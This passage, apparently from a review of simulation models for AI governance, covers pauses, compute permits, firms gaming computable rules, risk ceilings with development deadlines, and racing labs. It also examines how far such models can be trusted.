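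Leaks also can't take a project beyond the research being leaked. Once the follower in Gan's model catches up with the paused leader, it has only its own research. With 1% of the national compute, it would then take around 200 years to reach the model's final milestone, which a leader at full speed reaches in 18 months. The exact figure deserves little weight, but it suggests that the two sides are partly arguing about different things. Leaked algorithms could plausibly bring a hidden project up to a paused frontier, but getting far beyond it would take either a lot of chips or a steady supply of new ideas from outside.

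Better algorithms also make a project easier to hide. At RAND's rate, work that needs a site of 100,000 H100-equivalents today would need only 10,000 in a little over two years. Koopmanschap and Barten think the larger site would be difficult to conceal, while the smaller one is at the edge of what inspectors can reliably find even if nobody tries to hide it. *Introducing Plan A* concedes that once a university-sized cluster is enough to train a dangerous AI, no agreement between countries that distrust each other can work.

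Letting compute grow leaves a small hidden project further behind, since 1.5 million hidden chips are 0.75% of 200 million but only 0.075% of two billion. But in Gan's model, the same growth lets a country with declared chips catch up faster each year. Halting chip production would keep the catch-up time from shrinking, but the hidden chips would remain at 0.75% of the world's supply until they wore out.

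## What happens when firms and governments react to the policy?

A policy may change how developers use their chips as well as how many they have, and a chip count misses changes in use. Bornstein and Bedi (2026) argue in *AI Cap-and-Trade* that American export rules had this effect in China. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer short of the best hardware, found ways to activate only part of a model at a time and to compress what it holds in memory, and it matched frontier models at a fraction of the cost. Suppose an export ban halves a rival's chips, and the shortage pushes its developers to double their efficiency. The ratio of the leader's chips to the rival's doubles, but the rival can still train the same models as before.

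Some of that efficiency would probably have come without the ban. Bornstein and Bedi also report that Google, which was not under an export ban, cut its emissions per prompt more than thirtyfold. A modeller therefore can't attribute all the later efficiency gains to the ban. But leaving the response out of the model means assuming it is zero, which is also a guess.

System dynamics models and agent-based models can both represent how firms and governments react to a policy. A system dynamics model repeatedly calculates flows from the current stocks, such as chips or public anger, and uses them to update the stocks, so an effect can feed back into its own cause. RAND has built a dynamic economic model of two economies competing over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human-level ability in all areas. It tracks the gaps between the economies in technology, deployment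 and hardware. These gaps affect one another, so a lead in chips can grow or shrink after the policy that created it.

An agent-based model has no equation for the whole, so any overall pattern has to come out of the actors' separate decisions.

Many system dynamics projects start with a causal loop diagram, which shows what influences what but has no numbers. Reddy (2026) uses one in *Why AI Governance Keeps Prioritising Speed Over Safety* to explain why governments find it hard to turn back from industrial policy to safety. Such a diagram can suggest why a policy might undermine itself, but modellers have to quantify the links to find out whether the effect is large enough to matter.

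### A model of pausing AI

AI Safety Camp, a programme in which small teams work on AI safety projects, produced a quantitative model in 2026. The project, described in *AI Safety Camp 11*, set out to map the routes to an international treaty pausing AI development, without assuming that a treaty was the best option. The resulting model, which Will Petillo, lwen2027 and colleagues describe in *Systems Dynamics Model for Pausing AI*, also covers domestic regulation and is meant for activists and policymakers.

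It has three layers. "Reality" contains the technology and the market. It feeds into "Perception", which holds present and future harms, and this feeds into "Response", where industry lobbying, activism and public concern shape regulation. Regulation then acts back on Reality by limiting growth. Four sets of feedback loops run through these layers:

- AI capabilities speed up their own growth, because better AI helps researchers build the next generation and attracts investment.
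- Safety research also benefits from better AI, but it has to keep up with systems that are getting more powerful.
- Growing capabilities cause harm and raise the risk of losing control, which makes the public angry and leads to regulation that slows capabilities down.
- Activists speed up the conversion of harm into regulation, and vested interests obstruct it.

Petillo and colleagues put every variable on a scale from 0 to 1. For capabilities, 1 means "full AGI", where they say many of the model's assumptions no longer hold. The scale makes very different variables easy to combine, but it removes their units. A regulator can't convert a capability of 0.6 into FLOP, so the model can't test whether a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP would meet a target. The variables also have to be continuous, so the model replaces sudden scandals, which probably drive much of the politics, with a smooth "incident rate".

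The team constantly struggled to decide what to include. *Closing the Loop*, a university guide to system dynamics, advises modelling a problem rather than a whole system, because otherwise there is no reason to leave anything out. The team applied this by requiring each variable to help complete a feedback loop that research supported and that related to limiting AI capabilities. The model still became so complex that they hid some of its logic in code to keep the diagram readable.

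The team hasn't done a sensitivity analysis, which would vary the parameters across reasonable ranges to see whether the results hold. They call it the natural next step and cite limited time and tools. Until someone does it, policymakers can't learn much from the simulation's output. The team would mostly agree, since they value the diagram more than the output. In response to the charge that such models give vague ideas false precision, they say that having to be precise exposed their own doubts. They also treat an implausible output as a sign of faulty logic. That is a sensible way to find mistakes, but a model adjusted until its output looks plausible can't then be used as evidence that its makers' intuitions were right.

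The team's main finding is that pressure for a new rule weakens, and time is lost, at every step between a new capability and the rule. If five steps each pass on 70% of the pressure, 17% arrives. Removing the loss from one step raises this to 24%. They therefore think that modest transparency laws could matter a lot if they help the government respond to incidents sooner. They think it matters even more to find steps where the pressure grows, which could happen if the public reacts to what an incident implies about the future or if politicians act before voters demand it.

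### When does regulation catch up?

The team also made a much smaller model, with a growing "capacity" and a "limiter" that holds it back. They describe its behaviour in words, and a simple pair of equations reproduces it. Let G be the gap between capacity and limiter:

growth of capacity = a · G

growth of limiter = b · G

The gap itself then grows at the rate a − b. If b is smaller than a, the gap keeps widening and capacity grows exponentially. If they are equal, the gap stays constant and capacity grows in a straight line. If b is larger, the gap closes and capacity levels off at

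starting capacity + a · (starting gap) / (b − a)

The table starts with a capacity of 1 and a limiter of 0, and sets a at 0.5:

| | b = 0.4 | b = 0.5 | b = 0.6 | b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity after 2 periods | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| After 10 periods | 9.6 | 6.0 | 4.2 | 2.0 |
| After 30 periods | 96 | 16 | 5.8 | 2.0 |
| In the long run | No limit | No limit | 6 | 2 |

The first three columns are nearly identical after two periods, although one of them ends at 6 and another never stops. Real data would be noisier, so a government could easily believe that its rules were keeping up when they weren't.

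Petillo and colleagues say that only the ratio of b to a determines the shape of the curve, and that everything else changes the timing and scale. That holds for the equations above, but they have no delay, and delay is half of the team's finding from the larger model. Suppose the limiter responds to the gap from four periods earlier, and growth stops if the limiter catches up. With b at 0.6, capacity grows exponentially forever, even though b is larger than a. With b at 1, the limiter does catch up, but only once capacity has reached about 109, compared with 2 without a delay. If the delay is two periods instead of four, capacity stops at 5.8.

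So a faster response can matter far more than it does in the smaller model, which supports what the team says about transparency laws. If capacity grows fivefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates frontier training compute does, and b is 20% larger than a, a delay of about 13 months is enough to keep the limiter from ever catching up. This figure comes from a toy model with an invented value for b, so it is too rough for planning legislation, but legislators often take longer than 13 months to respond.

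### Permits for AI compute

Tradable permits rely on companies' reactions, since each company decides whether to use less compute, become more efficient or buy permits from someone else. Bornstein and Bedi propose such a scheme for AI, modelled on carbon markets. Their main aims are to reduce emissions and give smaller companies a source of income, and catastrophic risk is secondary. The scheme covers inference (running finished AI models for customers) but not training, because they think a cap on all compute would be harsh and bad for research.

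Each company i gets free allowances every year according to the formula

Aᵢ = Oᵢ × B × Cᵢ

O is the company's output, here the FLOP it uses for inference. B is a benchmark for the energy needed per FLOP. Carbon markets often set their benchmarks at 90% of the industry average or at the level of the most efficient tenth of producers. C is an "assistance factor", normally 1, which the government can raise to reward clean energy or lower to punish past violations. A company that needs E units of energy per FLOP can therefore perform A/E FLOP before it has to buy more allowances. It can sell unused allowances or bank them for later years, and it pays a harsh penalty if it exceeds the allowances it holds.

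Two invented companies each use 100 units of compute. One needs 0.8 units of energy per unit of compute and the other needs 1.2, so the average is 1 and the benchmark is 0.9. Each gets 90 allowances. The efficient company uses 80 and can sell 10. The inefficient one needs 120 but has only 100 even after buying those 10, so it must cut its compute by a sixth or become more efficient.

This doesn't cap compute, though, because allowances rise with output. If both companies doubled their compute, the formula would eventually double their allowances. Bornstein and Bedi expect the benchmark to fall as companies become more efficient, which would "naturally" reduce the total FLOP used. But if B and E both halve, A/E stays the same, so energy use falls while compute stays the same.

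The formula's timing also matters. Bornstein and Bedi mention a two-year rolling average of output, which the EU uses for carbon. A steel mill's output doesn't change much in two years, but for a company whose inference triples every year, the average of the previous two years is only 22% of its current output. The scheme would then be extremely strict while that growth lasted and would loosen once it stopped.

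To test the idea, Bornstein and Bedi work out how much compute a company would choose to use. More compute improves its models with diminishing returns, and each unit costs a. Without permits, the best amount is

x = (k / a)^(1/(k+1))

where k describes how quickly the returns diminish. With permits at a price of b each, the a in this formula becomes a + b, because every unit a company uses is one it can't sell. With k = 1 and both prices at 0.01, compute falls from 10 to 7.1. Bornstein and Bedi conclude that companies provably use less compute under the scheme.

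The proof is correct, but it assumes a positive allowance price, which a real market would have to produce. Suppose all companies are identical and each gets 10 allowances. At the assumed price, each would want to use 7.1 and sell 2.9, but nobody would be buying. The price would drop to zero, and each company would go back to using 10. If they got 8 each, the price would settle at about 0.0056 and each would use exactly 8. The reduction therefore depends on how many allowances the government issues, but in the published formula that number has no effect on compute. Companies in the model also can't choose to become more efficient, even though the scheme is meant to encourage efficiency. The model covers a single year, so it leaves out banking of allowances.

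Bornstein and Bedi's model also leaves out monitoring. They propose penalties, but in their equations a company can't exceed its allowances. A real regulator would need to know how much compute each company used and what it was for. A company could label some of its inference as research, which is exempt and may run on the same chips. It could also waste compute on purpose, because higher output this year earns more allowances later. A useful simulation of compute permits would have to include these options and measure how many companies take one.

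### When firms learn where the line is

One simulation lets firms learn to exploit a rule, although the rule is unrelated to AI. In *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules*, Xufeng He (2026) examines what happens when regulators make rules "computable", meaning clear enough for a machine to check. Clear rules help honest firms comply, but they also help every firm learn exactly how much it can do without being penalised.

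In each run, 80 firms compete for 240 periods. They choose among seven strategies, from doing more than the rule requires to breaking it openly, and each strategy has its own costs, profits and harm to consumers. The firms learn by trial and error, tracking how well each strategy has worked, and they also copy profitable competitors. Each firm's conduct has a risk level, and the legal threshold starts at 0.58. The main measure is the share of firms whose risk level is legal but within 0.045 of the threshold.

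He's simulation measures this share twice, once from what firms actually do and once from what the regulator sees. An earlier version didn't separate the two, so better measurement alone could make firms appear to cluster near the threshold when their behavior had hardly changed.

The study compares five regimes, with 30 runs of each. Under the first two, the rule never changes. The third regulator adjusts the threshold and the number of audits when it sees harm or crowding. The fourth learns by trial and error, as the firms do. The anti-gaming regulator partly randomises its audits and adds a "guardrail", which triggers an intervention when harm looks high even if the firm is within the rule. These are the averages over the last 30% of each run:

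| Regime | Really near the line | Seem near the line | Consumer harm | Over the line | Rule churn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous, fixed | 36.7% | 28.1% | 0.175 | 22.3% | 0 |
| Computable, fixed | 41.1% | 40.3% | 0.202 | 27.1% | 0 |
| Computable, adaptive | 40.9% | 39.9% | 0.194 | 22.4% | 0.244 |
| Learning regulator | 38.2% | 37.5% | 0.183 | 18.5% | 3.111 |
| Anti-gaming | 38.0% | 37.3% | 0.177 | 21.1% | 0.200 |

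Making the rule computable moves about 4% of firms to the edge of legality, but the regulator sees the share of firms there rise by 12 points, so most of the apparent change comes from better measurement. Adjusting the rule in the ordinary way reduces harm a little but barely reduces the crowding at the edge. The learning regulator gets the fewest violations but keeps changing the rule, which real firms would find hard to cope with.

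The anti-gaming regime does best among the computable regimes on harm and crowding, mainly because of the guardrail. Removing the guardrail raises harm from 0.177 to 0.197, while removing the random element raises it only to 0.179. Replacing both with a third more audits leaves harm at 0.196. The regulator therefore reduces harm much more by checking for it directly than by checking compliance more often.

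The ambiguous rule has the lowest harm of the five regimes, though the paper gives this little attention. This isn't a good argument for vague laws, because in the simulation a more computable rule also makes firms copy each other more and makes loopholes more harmful. When only the regulator's measurement improves, harm is 0.179 and 37.6% of firms are near the line, both close to the ambiguous case. The result therefore depends on the other effects, which the modelers chose to include.

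He says explicitly that this is a synthetic model of rules in general and that its numbers don't estimate how real firms behave. The study's very small p-values only show that the differences would hold with another set of random seeds. Some of the simulated firms' behaviour is also strange. Under the fixed computable rule, nearly half still openly break the law even in a variant with high penalties. That might fit a badly policed market with many small firms, but it's a poor description of a few famous AI companies that regulators watch closely.

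### What carries over to compute thresholds

A compute threshold is a very clear rule, because a developer can calculate whether a planned training run will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP before spending anything on it. If clear rules encourage firms to approach the limit, a compute threshold should too. But the simulation's percentages don't carry over to AI developers. The simulated firms learn over 240 periods, whereas a developer might make only a few very large training runs a year and would be more likely to ask its lawyers than to learn by trial and error.

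The distinction between conduct and measurement also applies to compute reports. If a regulator saw many reports just under 10²⁵ FLOP, developers might have trained smaller models, or they might equally have trained the same models and reported the lower of the two standard estimates. It would be hard to tell which had happened, because the simulated firms near the threshold are within about 8% of it and the European Commission accepts a 30% error in reported compute.

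More inspections wouldn't necessarily solve this. Burnat and Davidson (2026) use synthetic tests in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* to separate two weaknesses, audits that miss the periods that matter and audits that rely on poor evidence. They find that the two need different remedies. A modeller who represents monitoring as a single probability of detection can't tell which weakness a larger budget would fix.

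The guardrail is roughly like the Commission's power to classify models below the EU threshold as systemic risks. In the simulation, it works best when harm is easy to observe. That would be a problem for AI because the harms that worry regulators most haven't happened yet, so the Commission would have to rely on tests of what a model can do.

Even then, firms may move to something the rule doesn't count. Under the anti-gaming regime, the share of firms using the simulation's loophole strategy rises from 11.4% to 12.6%. For AI developers, the obvious loophole is to gain capability outside training, as reasoning models already do at run time. The position paper *Comprehensive AI Governance Requires Addressing Non-Model Capability Gains* lists better software around the model as another way. A simulation that lets developers choose only the size of a training run would leave out this response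 and make the threshold look more effective than it is.

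## Can a slower pace meet both a risk ceiling and a deadline?

Developers can also react to a policy by changing how fast they advance. Economists have modelled this choice, assuming that speed raises the chance of a disaster that would hurt every developer, and that safety research lowers that chance. A regulator who slows development then has two targets, a ceiling on risk and a deadline. The deadline is needed because too long a delay could let a rival take the lead.

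Suppose that deploying a new AI system today would carry a 20% risk of disaster, and that t years of safety work multiply this risk by exp(−st), where s is the productivity of the work. Getting down to a 2% ceiling takes

t = ln(20/2) / s

which is 4.6 years if s is 0.5 and 9.2 years if s is 0.25. The developer can meet a six-year deadline only if s is at least 0.38. If every value from 0.25 to 0.5 were equally likely, the policy would meet both targets in 46% of runs. Relaxing the ceiling helps less than one might expect. With s at 0.25, even a 4% ceiling would take 6.4 years.

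### One lab with two limits

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, builds a fuller version with one AI lab and one regulator. As in his model of a pause between two countries, compute doubles every six months. The lab divides it among customers, capability research and safety research. The regulator has to commit to a rule before knowing how productive safety research is. Three equations do most of the work:

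speed of progress = φ · √(compute used for capability research)

monthly growth of S = a · 0.086 · (0.5 + 0.5 · √(safety's share of compute / 5%))

monthly hazard = (h + k · speed of progress) · e^(−S)

The hazard is the rate per month at which humans irreversibly lose control of AI, given that they haven't lost it yet. S is the stock of safety knowledge and a is the unknown productivity. φ rises tenfold as AI gets better at AI research. The hazard comes from having a model of a given ability in use (h) and from each step to a stronger model (k). Slower progress adds months of exposure to h but doesn't change the size of the steps.

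The numbers come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. At full speed, AI takes 18 months to get from automating software engineering to beating top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, with a 75% chance of catastrophe on the way. A regime that capped each company's risk would lower the chance of catastrophe to about 40%. Gan treats this regime as a 12-month pause at the start, which gives the 0.086 in the second equation when a is 1. His deadline allows each milestone to arrive at most 12 months late, because a rival would need about a year to catch up. His ceiling is a combined hazard of 0.0492 a month for three companies, close to the project's example of 1% per company.

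Without any safety knowledge, the final model's own hazard would be 2.82 a month by the end, which is 57 times the ceiling. (Hazard is a rate, not a probability, so it can exceed 1.) Safety research therefore has to halve it 5.8 times. Even if the lab uses all of its compute for safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the total is 17.2 of the 30 months available. If safety research is less than 0.57 (17.2/30) times as productive as the fitted value, no policy can meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

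That calculation leaves no compute for building the AI, so Gan also looks for a policy that works. In this policy, the lab does only safety research for a year. Its compute has then quadrupled, so it can repeat the original 18 months of progress with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and spend the rest on safety. This meets both the risk ceiling and the deadline if productivity is at least 0.69. Between 0.57 and 0.69, nobody knows whether any policy can meet both.

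Putting other targets into Gan's formulas moves both limits:

| Assumptions | Impossible below | Achievable from |
|---|---|---|
| Gan's scenario | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Ceiling of exactly 1% a month per company | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Deadline of 6 months | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Full-speed risk of 25%, same ceiling | 0.35 | 0.46 |

Meeting both targets is harder with the shorter deadline than with the tighter risk ceiling. The shorter deadline is also plausible, since the AI Futures Project estimates the leading country's lead at only four to eight months.

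Keeping the hazard within the ceiling also doesn't guarantee a low total risk. A lab that stayed right at the ceiling for 30 months would run a 77% risk of catastrophe, slightly more than at full speed. Gan's policy has a total risk of 8% at a productivity of 0.69, because its hazard reaches the ceiling only at the last milestone. A regulator who cares about total risk would be safer setting a target for it directly, which Gan mentions as an alternative.

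The policy also leaves customers with no service for 30 months, and they lose 13% of the value of five years of service. If the regulator could rule out any productivity below the fitted value, a milder version with 7.5 months of initial safety work would reduce the loss to 4.1%.

### What the lab does with the delay

Gan uses the same scenario in two other papers. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, asks whether customers or capability research should give up compute for safety. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, adds competing labs. Taken together, the three papers allow a comparison of policies at the fitted productivity:

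| Policy | Months to the final milestone | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 18 | 75% |
| Customers give up some compute for safety | 18 | 51% |
| Capability research capped at 7.7% of compute, safety stays at 5% | 30 | 47% |
| One-year pause at the start, with research compute moved to safety | 30 | 15% |
| One year of safety research only, then all spare compute on safety | 30 | 2% |

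The last three policies all cause a year's delay, yet their risks range from 47% to 2%. If the freed compute goes to customers, a cap on capability research reduces risk only a little, and barely more than the policy with no delay.

If safety research achieves nothing, slowing down can increase the risk. A similar cap then raises it by 5.4 percentage points, because the lab spends longer with each dangerous model. Making the lab do its research with models 21 months old raises it by 16.8 points. An early one-year pause still lowers the risk by 4.7 points, but only because the lab later has more compute and gets through the most dangerous levels faster. That result assumes that rushing isn't disproportionately dangerous, and many people who worry about pauses think it is.

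If safety research is less productive than expected, a fixed limit on research compute keeps the same dates but leaves a higher risk, while a risk ceiling holds the hazard down by delaying progress. In Gan's scenario, one way of enforcing the ceiling causes a delay of 12 months at the fitted productivity, 25 months at half of it and 52 months at a quarter.

In the allocation paper, the regulator minimises risk while customers lose at most 11.5% of the value of their service during the 18 months. That value rises with the square root of compute, so the loss is

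1 − √(new customer share / old customer share)

Customers' share of the lab's compute can then fall from 45% to 35.2%, and safety's share can rise from 5% to 14.8%. Nearly tripling safety's compute speeds up learning by only about 36%, because half of learning needs no dedicated compute and the other half has diminishing returns. Using more of safety's compute early, when what is learned lowers the risk from every later model, brings the risk to 51%. If the full-speed risk is 25%, the same approach cuts it to 14%.

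Taking the compute from capability research instead would cut about 25% more hazard per unit, but customers would wait longer for the finished AI. Gan finds that the compute should come from customers if they will get more than 63.5% of the lab's compute once development ends, and from capability research as well if they will get less. This answer also depends on his assumption that half of compute goes to capability research, and it flips if that share reaches about 64%. Anthropic's 2026 accounts show at least 73% of its compute spending going to uses other than serving paying customers, and on those figures research is the better source.

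### Why labs don't slow down by themselves

The paper on competing labs has three of them. Each chooses what share of its compute to spend on capability research, and a catastrophe at any lab wipes out all three. A lab's payoff is

e^(−H) · e^(−rT) · (Π · p + B)

where H is the industry's total hazard, T the date the lab finishes, r its discount rate, Π the prize for commercial leadership, p its chance of winning, and B what it keeps either way. A one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against each rival by 2.5.

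A lab accepts another month of delay only if that month cuts total hazard by at least

N · r + κ · (N − 1) · π

Here N is the number of labs, κ measures how much a head start helps, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With Gan's numbers, the hurdle is 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5, or about 8.3% a month. A rule that binds every lab equally lowers the hurdle to r, or 0.25% a month, because one of them wins the prize however fast they all go.

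Racing labs finish in 18 months with a 75% risk. The common rule that is best for the labs jointly takes 69 months and lowers the risk to 6%. If the rule may add at most 12 months of delay, the risk is 47%, a reduction of 28 percentage points instead of 69.

There is some reason to doubt the 6% figure, because it depends on labs spending 0.06% of their compute on capability research for almost six years while their total compute grows about 2,900-fold. It's hard to see why anyone would keep building chips at that rate. The model assumes that compute grows regardless of policy, which Gan lists as one of its limits.

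Restraint by one lab lowers the risk much less. If a lab adopts the common rule alone, its rivals cut their research share from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls only to 57%. In September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that doesn't limit speed. Gan's model implies that the accord won't slow the race. Even if the accord led every lab to spend 25% of its compute on safety, they would race harder in response, and the risk would still be 54%.

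If every lab published its capability findings immediately, though, none could get ahead, so in the model they would slow to the common pace without a rule. Gan concedes that real releases are late and incomplete, and that they also reach foreign rivals.

These results don't show that prizes cause real labs to race. Gan sets κ so that labs choose to spend half their compute on research, which makes the 18 months and the 75% inputs rather than results. When the full-speed risk is 25%, the contest for the prize explains an average of 44% of the gap between racing and the common rule across two methods of calculation, compared with 65% in the main case. If the full-speed risk is below about 12%, no value of κ makes labs choose exactly half, because impatience alone would push them to spend more than that. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median risk estimates of 5% to 10%, though these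 aren't for an 18-month race.

### Putting a price on compute

A regulator could also slow labs by taxing compute. Gan's papers simulate limits on how labs divide their compute, but they don't simulate a price on it. They do cite work by Jensen and colleagues on compute prices and safety subsidies, and a question from the economist Jones about whether a tax on AI chips should fund safety research.

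Gan's equations still give an idea of how large a tax would have to be. Halving research compute delays the final milestone by only four months, because speed depends on the square root of compute and the lab's compute keeps growing. Delaying it by a year requires cutting research's share of compute from 50% to 7.7%, a factor of 6.5. If demand is inversely proportional to price, research compute has to cost 6.5 times as much as it otherwise would. If doubling the price cuts demand by only about 30%, it has to cost 42 times as much.

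A regulator who doesn't know how labs respond to prices can't tell how much delay a tax will cause, which is a problem when there's a deadline. A cap makes the delay more predictable, but a tax raises money that could pay for safety research.

### Each firm wants to stop second

Two firms that want to avoid disaster might stop advancing their technology even without a regulator. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance at the same speed until each stops for good. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. Only advancing risks disaster, so the risk ends once both have stopped. A firm wants to continue as long as the percentage gain in profit from another step exceeds the added chance of losing everything.

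In one of their illustrations, advancing raises profit at a rate of 0.8 when the firms are level, and the hazard is 0.2 · e^(0.4t). The two are equal at

t = ln(0.8 / 0.2) / 0.4 ≈ 3.5

If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes past this point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will stop too. A firm whose rival never started would stop at about 1.9.

However, this example shows that two firms can coordinate perfectly on stopping and still break any reasonable risk ceiling. Adding up the hazard gives a 78% chance of disaster by 3.5, and 44% by 1.9. The units are arbitrary and nobody has calibrated the model.

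When news of a stop arrives late, the firm that stops first falls behind while its rival keeps advancing, and the danger continues. If monitoring is precise enough, both firms still stop in finite time in every equilibrium (a set of strategies that neither firm would change alone), but each would rather stop second, after confirming that the other has stopped. If monitoring is too slow, there is also an equilibrium in which both race until disaster.

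The outcome also depends on trust. Fudenberg and Koh let each firm suspect that its rival is a "crazy type" that never stops. With little trust, both firms always race to disaster. With moderate trust, they may stop immediately or race forever, and faster monitoring can make things worse because a firm loses less by waiting to see what its rival does. With a lot of trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. In the AI research newsletter *Import AI 468*, Clark compares the need for both trust and verification to nuclear arms control.

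Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let firms slow down, pause and restart. Safety advances at its own steady speed g, and there is danger only when the leading firm is ahead of it. If α is how fast a firm's own progress raises its profit and β how fast its rival's progress lowers it, two cutoffs decide the outcome:

(1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α

When the hazard is below the lower cutoff, the firms race. Between the cutoffs, either racing or keeping pace with safety can last. Above the upper cutoff, constant racing is no longer an equilibrium. With α = 2 and β = 1, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1 if safety advances at half the firms' top speed, and 0.1 and 0.2 if it advances at 90% of that speed. Faster safety research therefore makes voluntary restraint easier, as well as making each model safer. Hiding internal models makes restraint harder, because a firm can build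 a bigger lead before its rival notices.

These firms all weigh the hazard carefully, which real decision-makers may not do. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people chose repeatedly between safe steps and faster, unsafe ones that could lose them their winnings. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no significant difference. In follow-up analyses, people chose unsafe steps more often when their rival had just done so, and also tended to when they were behind. The participants weren't running AI companies and risked only their own winnings in the game, so this is modest evidence that a model in which labs slow down because the hazard rises could be too optimistic.

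### The numbers nobody has measured

The main weakness of these models is that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe, or what the hazard is to begin with. Gan acknowledges both problems. The first is by far the more serious, because in his year-of-safety-first policy, halving the productivity of safety research loses as much protection as underestimating the hazard 30-fold.

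The fitted productivity depends on a judgement that the risk-cap regime would leave a 40% risk. When the equations are refitted with a risk above about 53%, the year-of-safety-first policy no longer meets both the risk ceiling and the deadline, and above about 59% no policy can. Forecasters' estimates of AI risk differ by far more than the gap between 40% and either threshold.

The result also depends on the form of the equation. Gan assumes that each halving of the hazard is as easy as the last. If each took 20% longer than the one before, the minimum of 17.2 months would become about 28 months, leaving almost no time to build anything. He does test the case where half of all safety knowledge becomes obsolete as AI improves, and finds that his policy would then need productivity above the fitted value.

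Gan first replies that the magnitudes are judgements and that his mathematical results don't depend on them. That is true, but a regulator would need the magnitudes. He also says that a lower full-speed risk leaves the required productivity unchanged. This holds only because he lowers the ceiling in proportion. With a fixed ceiling, the required productivity falls by about a third (last row of the first table).

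His best reply is that a regulator only needs to rule out low values of the productivity, which is much easier than knowing its actual value. Researchers would look for evidence that safety work reduces danger and that its lessons carry over to stronger models. But the evidence would have to come from tests on today's models, and such tests are only a proxy for the risk of catastrophe.

Fudenberg and Koh avoid made-up calibrations by proving general results, but they assume that both firms know the hazard and agree on it. A rational firm that thought the danger was tiny would keep going and would look to its rival just like the "crazy type". Disagreement about the hazard could therefore destroy the trust that stopping depends on, even if each firm could see exactly what the other was doing.

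## How far can the numbers be trusted?

Gan's slowdown policies depend on the productivity of safety research, which nobody has measured. A bad guess about an input like this one can make a simulation misleading, but so can other errors. Verification checks whether the code does what the equations say, since the programmer may have typed one wrongly. Sensitivity analysis checks whether the conclusion holds for parameters other than the ones the modeller picked. Back-testing checks whether the model behaves like the real world, by comparing its output with events that the modeller didn't use to fit it.

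Small models can be verified by hand. In Gan's model of a pause between two countries, cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of discovery reaches 0.7/2.2, or 32%. If inspectors discover cheating at a constant rate of λ per month, and the cheater needs T months to catch up, the chance of discovery in that time is 1 − e^(−λT), so λT must be at least 0.383. Monitoring costs 27λ, and neither country will pay more than 1.5. T must therefore be at least 27 × 0.383 / 1.5 = 6.89 months, which is the cutoff Gan reports.

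Someone needs to read the code of larger programs, because it can contain mistakes that nobody could spot from the published results. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the economist Parker Whitfill found one such mistake in the code behind a much-cited 2024 estimate of algorithmic progress, though it barely affected the numbers. *GPS-Bench* reports another in its own program, which broke ties in an arbitrary order and silently flipped some of the "correct" answers between runs.

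The main models described so far do unevenly on the three tests:

| Model | Does the code match the equations? | Do the results survive other parameters? | Does it reproduce events outside its data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Manning, AI models above a threshold | Unclear: two published tests have identical results | Partly: 137 to 359 models instead of 165 | Mostly: 23 projected for 2024, 24 recorded |
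| Epoch AI, the same count | No outside check known | Partly: the count varies widely with spending | Yes, roughly, for 2024 |
| Institute for Progress, chip exports | Readers can redo the arithmetic | Yes for large sales, no for a ban | Untested: the sales didn't happen |
| AI Futures Project, hidden chips | No outside check known | It gives a range, but no known test | Untestable: no such agreement exists |
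| Gan, pause between two countries | The main cutoff is right | Some do, some don't | Untestable: no such agreement exists |
| AI Safety Camp, pausing AI | No outside check known | Untested | Untested |

Only the counts of AI models have passed anything like a back-test, and they address the easiest question. An unsigned treaty has no record to compare a simulation with, but modellers could still check some of the simulation's assumptions. They could compare an assumed smuggling rate with past smuggling, for example, or an assumed detection time with how long earlier weapons programmes stayed secret.

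### Two parameters that matter only together

The simplest sensitivity analysis changes one parameter at a time and leaves the rest at their starting values. It's quick to run and its results are easy to read, but it can miss an important parameter.

Suppose a model of chip exports starts with Washington banning H200 sales to China and Beijing ready to turn the chips away anyway. With the Institute for Progress's figures and no smuggling, the American advantage in new compute is:

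| | Beijing refuses the chips | Beijing admits them |
|---|---|---|
| Washington bans sales | 31 | 31 |
| Washington allows sales up to the January cap | 31 | 13 |

Changing only Washington's decision leaves the advantage at 31, and so does changing only Beijing's. An analyst who varied one decision at a time would conclude that neither government matters, although together they can cut the advantage by more than half.

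Global sensitivity analysis avoids this by varying all the parameters at once, usually in a Monte Carlo simulation, and dividing the variance of the results among the parameters and their combinations. If each government is equally likely to choose either option, Washington's decision alone accounts for a third of the variance, Beijing's alone for another third, and the combination of the two for the remaining third.

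These shares depend on the probabilities the analyst assigns. If Beijing has only a 10% chance of admitting the chips, Washington's own share falls to about 5%, while Beijing's decision and the combination of the two decisions account for about 47% each. An error in Beijing's probability would therefore distort the estimate of how much Washington's decision matters.

The effect of changing a parameter also depends on what else the modeller changes with it. Gan refits his pause model with a full-speed takeoff (the time AI needs to get from automating software engineering to the final milestone) of 36 months instead of 18. The last date at which the countries can still afford enough monitoring hardly moves, from 18.9 to 19.1 months. If they also do matched safety research, it moves from 25.5 to 31.7 months, which is the end of the period his game covers. But if he lengthens the proposed pause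 in proportion to the takeoff, the date with matched research is 27.8 months. Both 31.7 and 27.8 months are valid results for a takeoff that is twice as long.

### What varying the parameters can't find

Both methods vary only the parameters already in the model. If the modeller treats legal imports as Washington's decision alone, no run will show Beijing blocking imports that Washington has approved, however widely prices, budgets and factory outputs are varied. Structural uncertainty is therefore more dangerous than an uncertain parameter. Readers can see the effect of an uncertain parameter in a wide range of results, but a missing link leaves the range narrower than it should be.

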